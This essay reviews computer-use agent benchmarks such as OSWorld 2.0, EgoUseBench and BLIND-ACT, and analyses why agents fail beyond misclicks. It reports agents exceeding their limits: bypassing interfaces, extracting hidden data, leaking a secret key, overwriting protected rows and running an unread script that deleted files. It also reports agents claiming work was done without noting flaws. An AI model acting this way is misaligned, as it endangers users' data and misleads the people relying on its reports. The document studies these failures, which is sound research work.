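OSWorld itself changed between the early and late studies. Its developers at XLANG Lab revised it in July 2025. According to their announcement, *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), about ten people spent roughly two months fixing more than 300 reported problems. Some websites had changed or started blocking agents, some instructions were ambiguous, and some scoring scripts rejected valid solutions. One task required the agent to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, but the instruction didn't specify what to do with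 the empty line between them. The revised script accepts either choice.

XLANG Lab says it mainly changed the scoring scripts and rewrote instructions only when necessary, but Epoch AI says the revision changed most of the instructions and that the developers have since edited another 10%. About 10% of tasks also depend on live web data, so they can become easier or harder without edits. Small differences between old and new scores are therefore unreliable.

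The revision doesn't seem to have made OSWorld much easier overall. OpenAI reported 38.1% for its Computer-Using Agent on the original benchmark, while the version of the model available to developers scored 30.5% on the revised one. The harnesses may have differed, so this is only weak evidence.

Fixing the scoring scripts would also tend to raise the share of failures caused by misclicks. When a script stops rejecting valid solutions, the number of recorded failures falls, and misclicks make up a larger part of those that remain.

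Faulty tasks that remain in the benchmark can lower the share of failures caused by misclicks as agents improve. Epoch AI estimates that about 10% of tasks, or roughly 36, have serious errors. If these 36 tasks were impossible to pass, they would account for 11% of the failures of an agent that failed 90% of the benchmark. For an agent that failed 14%, as Claude Fable 5 did, they would account for about 70%, so misclicks could explain at most about 30%.

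The real effect is probably smaller, because some of the benchmark's errors make a task too easy to pass and the developers have continued to correct the benchmark. Still, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* found that ten of 57 recorded OSWorld failures were not the agent's fault.

### Longer tasks and repaired errors

Newer benchmarks also have longer tasks, which give agents more chances to make a mistake. If each action succeeds with probability p and the agent can't repair any errors, it completes a task of n actions with probability pⁿ.

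| Success per action | 30 actions | 318 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 4% |
| 99.5% | 86% | 20% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 73% |

A typical OSWorld run has roughly 30 actions. In OSWorld 2.0, agents average more than 250 steps per run, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard. An agent that gets 99% of its actions right could therefore look fairly reliable on OSWorld and almost useless on OSWorld 2.0.

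Claude Opus 5 fully completes 44.3% of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks at its highest effort setting. It would need to get 99.7% of its actions right to reach that rate in runs of 318 actions without repairing any errors. In *OSWorld-Pro*, the same model made progress with 89% of its clicks. The tasks were different, but the gap suggests that many unproductive clicks are harmless or that the agent repairs the damage.

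If an agent makes errors at rate e and repairs a fraction r of them, its effective success rate per action is

p = 1 − e(1 − r)

An agent that makes errors in 1% of its actions but repairs 90% of them has an effective success rate of 99.9% per action. It completes 318 actions 73% of the time, compared with 4% if it repaired no errors. Another agent could get the same result by making a tenth as many errors and repairing none. Success rates on long tasks therefore don't show whether agents have become better at clicking accurately or at recovering from errors.

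Better recovery can also lower the share of failures caused by misclicks. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions are misclicks, 0.2% are planning errors, and the first unrepaired error ruins the run. If the agent repairs no errors, misclicks cause 1/1.2, or 83%, of the failures. If it misclicks just as often but repairs 90% of its misclicks and none of its planning errors, misclicks cause 0.1/0.3, or 33%, of the failures.

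Agents seem to repair execution errors more easily than other kinds, as Hu and colleagues' restarts showed, but earlier agents often struggled to recover even from simple slips. In one of Xie and colleagues' examples, an agent shopping for women's jerseys in Nike's online store meant to click a product category. It miscalculated the coordinates, clicked the favourite button instead, and couldn't get back to where it had been.

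Extra steps alone don't fix most failed runs. Zhang and colleagues let Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue 144 failed runs after they had reached the 50-step limit, and it completed 12.5% of the tasks. Running out of steps was probably the main obstacle in only about one in eight of these failures. The model completed 25.7% with an automatic diagnosis of the first error and notes on similar failures, and 29.2% with the human annotators' diagnosis.

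### Evidence that doesn't depend on labels

Single-click tests avoid most of these problems. The model can't use a terminal or correct a missed click, and nobody has to decide which error caused a run to fail. The large gains by OpenAI's general models on ScreenSpot-Pro are therefore much better evidence of improved clicking than the drop in misclicks' share of failures.

Test software can still make a model's aim look worse than it is. In an example from *GUI-Primitives* (2026), GPT-5's click landed far from its target on a 4K screenshot because the test didn't scale the coordinates back up. Similar faults could have lowered some early scores.

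Overall failure rates also provide a check that doesn't depend on how researchers label errors. GPT-4V failed about 88% of OSWorld's tasks even in its best setting. If the 550 sampled failures were typical, at least 66% of its attempts failed and contained an inaccurate click. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed 44% of the tasks in Zhang and colleagues' test, so even if every failed run contained a misclick, the share would be well below 66%.

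The comparison also holds when the agent has no command-line tool. GPT-5.5 failed 33% of the 244 OSWorld tasks when Shi and colleagues limited it to the graphical interface. That set excludes tasks that use several programs, which are often harder, but that exclusion probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

These limits show that far fewer attempts now fail after a misclick, but better planning and recovery may have contributed as much as more accurate clicking. The test of OpenAI's o3 with and without Jedi-7B comes closer to isolating the effect of clicking, because o3 was the planner in both set-ups.

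## Failures that remain when the click lands where intended

Some recent agents make almost no clicking errors on ordinary office software. In Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), agents attempted 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. They worked only from screenshots, without an accessibility tree or direct file access, and a program graded each saved file item by item. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving.

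### Misreading the screen

Reading errors caused most of the remaining losses. Artificial Analysis examined the points that seven models lost and attributed between 48% and 100% of each model's losses to misreading. GPT-6 Astra, Terra and Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, so they lost few points.

Two tasks, Memorial Cards and Music Charts, account for most of the points the leading models lost. They account for all of the points Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those Astra lost. Both tasks require the agent to follow a drawn line, and an agent that follows it to the wrong value can still type that value into the right cell.

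The tasks have short, explicit briefs, and most allow only 120 turns. An agent that does well on them may still struggle when it has to gather the requirements itself.

### Losing track of a long task

OSWorld 2.0, which XLANG Lab, Snorkel AI and other collaborators released in June 2026, tests much longer work. It has 108 tasks, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task. About two thirds of the tasks require at least two applications or websites, and the agent often has to find the information it needs in files, emails and earlier records. New messages can arrive during a run and change the task. In some tasks, the agent can question a simulated user, an AI model that answers from a fixed set of facts.

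XLANG Lab and its collaborators inspected runs from all the models they tested and concluded that agents handled individual clicks and commands well but lost track of the overall task. They give examples but don't count each kind of failure, so the share due to misclicks is unknown. Some agents also had few chances to misclick. For example, 78% of GPT-5.5's activity involved code, programming interfaces and file operations.

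In one task, the agent has to file an expense claim by reading the company's rules, finding receipts in an email account, matching them to bank charges and copying personal details from an earlier report. Opus 4.7 kept track of much of this evidence, but the claim it submitted got details of the daily allowance and the attachments wrong. XLANG Lab attributes such errors to agents keeping important facts only in their compressed reasoning, where details from early in a run can disappear.

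In a purchase-order task, a chat message overrides an earlier rule while the agent is reading another request. A later correction changes the budget and vendor rules. Opus 4.7 preserved the workbook's structure but missed an approval concerning Salesforce. GPT-5.5 edited the workbook's underlying code and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases as new rows.

Agents also guessed or carried on when they should have asked. One task involves a DS-2019, the form a student needs for a J-1 visa, and the application is missing its financial evidence. Weaker agents submitted it without asking the user for the evidence. Only six of the 108 tasks test whether an agent asks for help at the right time. On those six, Opus 4.7 earned 52.0% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 43.1%.

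Agents that skip a check can produce work that looks finished but is wrong. In the engineering program FreeCAD, agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a plausible support bracket with the wrong geometry. They had not kept track of which dimension belonged to which feature or checked the finished shape against the drawing.

The bracket is one of 45 tasks that XLANG Lab tagged as needing visual or spatial precision. GPT-5.5 earned 51.2% of the credit on these tasks and Opus 4.7 earned 43.9%, while both earned about 49% on the whole benchmark. The tagged tasks were somewhat harder than average for Opus 4.7 but not for GPT-5.5. The scores don't measure pointer accuracy, because most of these tasks involve other difficulties too. Agents scored lowest on tasks where they had to infer unstated information, track many items, resolve conflicting sources or respond to changes during the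 run.

In six tasks, the interface keeps moving. On a hotel-booking site, a promotional pop-up drifts across the page while the agent decides what to do. The agent locates the close button in its screenshot, but the pop-up has moved by the time the harness clicks. This is technically a misclick, but more accurate grounding wouldn't prevent it. The agent needs to act sooner or predict where the button will be.

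Such tasks help explain why agents can fail at work that people find easy. Among tasks that take a person less than half an hour, 44.4% were hard for agents, meaning that the five models XLANG Lab compared averaged less than 30% of the credit on each. Judging from the published percentages, this group could contain as few as nine tasks, so the exact figure means little.

### Full completion and partial credit

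Later reports give OSWorld 2.0 scores of 60% to 73% or more, but these are partial scores, not task completion rates. Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Epoch AI explains that the partial score is the average fraction of checkpoints an agent passes, while full completion requires passing every checkpoint in a task. At launch, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%.

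Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) labels the later figures as partial scores, but some news reports present them as success rates. *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark* (Cross, 2026) reported that Sai, an agent from Simular, had a 73% success rate and could handle roughly three quarters of the tasks without human intervention. According to Steel.dev, a site that tracks benchmark results, 73.0% was Sai's partial score, and the agent fully completed 28.25% of the tasks.

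The table combines figures from XLANG Lab, Snorkel AI and Steel.dev. The last column gives the average credit on tasks that the agent didn't fully complete:

credit on unfinished tasks = (partial score − full completion) / (1 − full completion)

| Model | Result from | Fully completed | Partial score | Credit on unfinished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | XLANG Lab | 13.0% | 49.5% | 42% |
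| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% | 49% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5, lower result | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5, higher result | Snorkel AI's leaderboard | 44.3% | 77.7% | 60% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | – | 72.6% | – |

Progress since June has been substantial by either measure. The best full-completion rate rose from 20.6% to 44.3%. But even the leading agents leave more than half the tasks unfinished, though they typically get well over half the credit on the unfinished ones. A user who needs a correct expense claim may get little benefit from one that passes 60% of the checks.

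The results also come from different versions of the test. The August release changed some tasks and the grading, and OpenAI and Google used a subset that works offline. Anthropic modified tasks and grading for its Fable 5.1 run. The two Opus 5 results, both at the highest effort setting, are 13 points apart on full completion, so readers can't use the table to rank models with similar scores.

Completion depended heavily on task length in the launch results. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. No model in that comparison completed any task longer than 163 minutes.

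### Understanding what an action changed

An agent that clicks the right control still has to work out what the click did. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (Pillai, Nayak and Chen, 2026) tests this ability with screen recordings of people working in about 15 Linux applications. Its 2,013 items, which a human reviewer checked, use two kinds of question.

In each of the 463 items of the first kind, the model sees three shuffled screenshots and has to put them in chronological order. In 105 of these items, one screenshot comes from a different recording, and the model has to identify it and order the other two. The prompt doesn't specify whether there is a stray screenshot, so there are 12 possible answers, and random guessing would be right 8.3% of the time.

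The second kind consists of 1,550 pairs of screens from before and after a single action. The model has to identify the action as a click, drag, scroll, text entry or key command, and supply details such as the position or the text.

Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best ordering scores of the eight models tested. It got 65.1% of the items right when all three screenshots belonged together and 65.7% when one did not.

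Claude Opus 4.8 was much better at spotting a stray screenshot than at working out which of the other two came first. In one setting, it identified 102 of 105 strays (97.1%) but also ordered the remaining two screenshots correctly in only 54 cases. That is 53% of the cases where it found the stray, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

Some models tended to repeat the order in which they received the images. This accounted for 38% to 46% of the wrong answers from GLM-4.6V and MiniMax M3, while the exact reverse order accounted for no more than 6%. Telling models what the person in the recording was trying to do raised their average success at finding strays by 6.9 points but lowered accuracy on items without a stray by 2.2 points.

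Models recognised clicks well but had more trouble with other actions. Pillai and colleagues measured this with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The best F1 was 0.96 for clicks and 0.76 for drags. Key commands were harder still, and the best model gave the exact keys for only 46.4% of them. Some commands barely change the screen. Saving a file, for example, may change only one character in the window's title bar.

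A working agent has an easier job than the ordering test in one respect, because it knows which action it requested and only has to judge whether the action worked. The test is closer to the problem an agent faces when its history contains old screenshots or an unexpected window appears. But an agent can do well on short tasks without being very good at ordering screenshots. MiniMax M3 does well on the original OSWorld, yet it ordered at most 39% of the screenshot sets correctly.

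### Acting on the wrong item

An agent may understand how a website works and still choose the wrong thing on it. *EgoUseBench* (Chen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) had agents put products in a cart, find tutorials or save places on local copies of parts of Amazon, YouTube and Google Maps.

Many of the tasks refer to objects in first-person video, such as footage from smart glasses, but in the ordinary computer-use setting the agent gets the full requirements in writing. Failing to match these requirements to a suitable item caused 90.2% of the labelled failures in this setting.

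Chen and colleagues call this failure "linking" and treat it as part of "context grounding". Here, grounding means matching a description to the right product, video or place, not to a position on the screen. If a user asks for flour tortillas and the agent adds corn tortillas to the cart, it has chosen the wrong element, not misclicked. The agents selected page elements by their identifiers in the accessibility tree, which rules out coordinate errors.

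The 90.2% comes mainly from two models. It represents 74 of 82 labelled failures, and Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.5-27B produced 67 of the 74.

| Model | Tasks completed | Labelled failures | Wrong item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 94.0% | 4 | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 89.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 77.5% | 30 | 30 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 39 | 37 |

Another 48 failures by these four models have no label. The total also leaves out UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model whose 199 labelled failures were all classed as invalid actions or errors in carrying out a choice. With UI-TARS included, wrong items would account for 26% of the labelled failures. The high percentage is therefore good evidence about Kimi and Qwen on these websites, but not about computer-use agents in general.

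When a request depended on the video, some agents chose an item without finding out what the user meant. In one run, a user preparing a salad asked for a spare of one of the tools in view. DeepSeek added a cutting board to the cart. Gemini 3.8 Flash asked which tool the user meant, and when the user described the scale behind the cutting board, it added a scale.

A run can succeed despite the same weakness. Another user asked for the candy right next to a blue Airheads bag, which had Trolli on its left and Russell Stover on its right. Terra asked which one the user meant and was told it was the one on the left. Gemini, DeepSeek and Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro chose Trolli without asking, and the scoring program accepted their answers too. In 69 of 78 successful runs audited, the agent made its final choice while the request could still have meant at least two items.

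Agents also failed to undo earlier choices. Terra saved a tutorial on repainting to a playlist, and the user then asked for one that also covered surface preparation. Terra found and saved a suitable tutorial, but it failed the task because it left the first one in the playlist. It still had eight steps left to remove the first tutorial.

Such changes were harder to handle when they came after the agent had finished. On 98 tasks, DeepSeek succeeded 73.5% of the time when the new request arrived while it was working and 53.1% of the time when the request arrived after it had finished. In most of the tasks where it failed only with the later request, it had found a valid new item but kept the old one.

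### Carrying out a request that needed a question

Sometimes the agent follows the user's request exactly, even though the request is unsafe, ambiguous or impossible. In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2026) call this blind goal-directedness, which they define as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety, reliability or context. Their benchmark, BLIND-ACT, has 90 tasks in three equal groups. In the first group, the instruction sounds harmless until the agent sees the material it refers to. In the second, the instruction leaves out something important. In the third, it contradicts itself or demands something impossible.

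In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that organises the files in a folder. The folder contains two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name and ran it without reading it, and the script deleted all the files. More accurate clicking would not have prevented the deletion, since the agents ran the script they intended to run.

Nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent, attempted the tasks. An AI judge found blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of cases on average, ranging from 63.3% for Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. The agents fully carried out the undesired action in 41.3% of cases. The judge's verdicts matched those of human annotators 93.75% of the time.

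Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through trial runs to make them reliably provoke the behaviour, so the 80.8% isn't an estimate of how often it occurs in normal use.

A more capable agent can do more damage in these situations. Qwen2.5-7B showed blind goal-directedness in 84.4% of tasks but completed the undesired action in only 21.1%. OpenAI's o4-mini showed it in 86.6% of tasks and completed the undesired action in 57.7%. Shayegani and colleagues attribute Qwen's low completion rate to its lack of skill. Greater click accuracy could therefore increase this kind of harm if the agent's judgement doesn't also improve.

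OSWorld 2.0 provides some evidence about newer models, although its tasks and measures are too different for it to count as a replication. XLANG Lab examined 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent published a project that contained a secret access key, and another filled the disk by downloading 372 MB of audio with only about 398 MB free.

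### What the agent and a person watching can see

These failures leave different signs on the screen. The table is based on the examples above and is for an observer who can see the screen but not the agent's reasoning.

| Failure | What the agent sees next | What a person could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a control that has moved | The pop-up is still open | The miss, immediately |
| Misread value | A plausible value in the right cell | The error, by comparing it with the source |
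| Missed message | Normal progress in the current program | The new message, if they are also following the chat |
| Wrong item | An updated cart or playlist | The wrong item, if they know what the user meant |
| Unsound request | The result the user asked for | The harm, if they question the request |

A moved pop-up is the easiest of these failures to notice, like the repeated actions that had no effect in the root-cause studies. The others often look like success, as many planning and perception errors did in OS-RecoveryEval.

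Agents' own reports are also a poor guide to whether they completed the task correctly. Artificial Analysis told the models to finish only when they believed the work was complete. In 349 of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

### Repairs that researchers have tested

Trying again helps less with these failures than it would with random slips. For four models in Artificial Analysis' tests, 29% to 54% of losses came from items the model got wrong on every attempt. Replacing the browser with code tools helped more, raising the top models' scores by 2 to 3 points, nearly all they had lost. Code can extract values directly from a file, so the model has less to read from an image.

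On OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 completed 13% of the tasks whether the limit was 150, 300 or 500 steps. Opus 4.7, using one action per step, improved from 4.6% to 13.0% when the limit rose from 150 to 300 steps, but only to 13.9% with 500. Extra steps alone did not fix most failures, as with Claude Sonnet 4.5's failed OSWorld runs.

Agents also spent little of their time fixing mistakes. Recovery and repair together made up less than 7% of each model's activity in XLANG Lab's analysis, while verification made up about 10% across the models. Agents sometimes noticed a problem and submitted the work anyway, so more checking may not help unless the agent acts on what it finds.

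Chen and colleagues tested alerts on 30 tasks in which the video changed but the request did not. The agent received no alert, a notice that the scene had changed, or that notice plus an accurate description of the scene.

| Model | No alert | Alert | Alert and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 25 of 30 | 26 of 30 | 26 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 13 of 30 | 15 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
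| Kimi K2.6 | 8 of 30 | 8 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

The gains are small, and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be due to chance. The descriptions also caused some new errors. DeepSeek sometimes selected an object that had just come into view when the user still wanted the original one.

Shayegani and colleagues tested two changes to the prompt on BLIND-ACT. Asking agents to consider safety, feasibility and context lowered the average rate of blind goal-directedness from 80.8% to 65.2%. Asking them to pause and reflect before acting lowered it to 61.4%, or about 55 of the 90 tasks.
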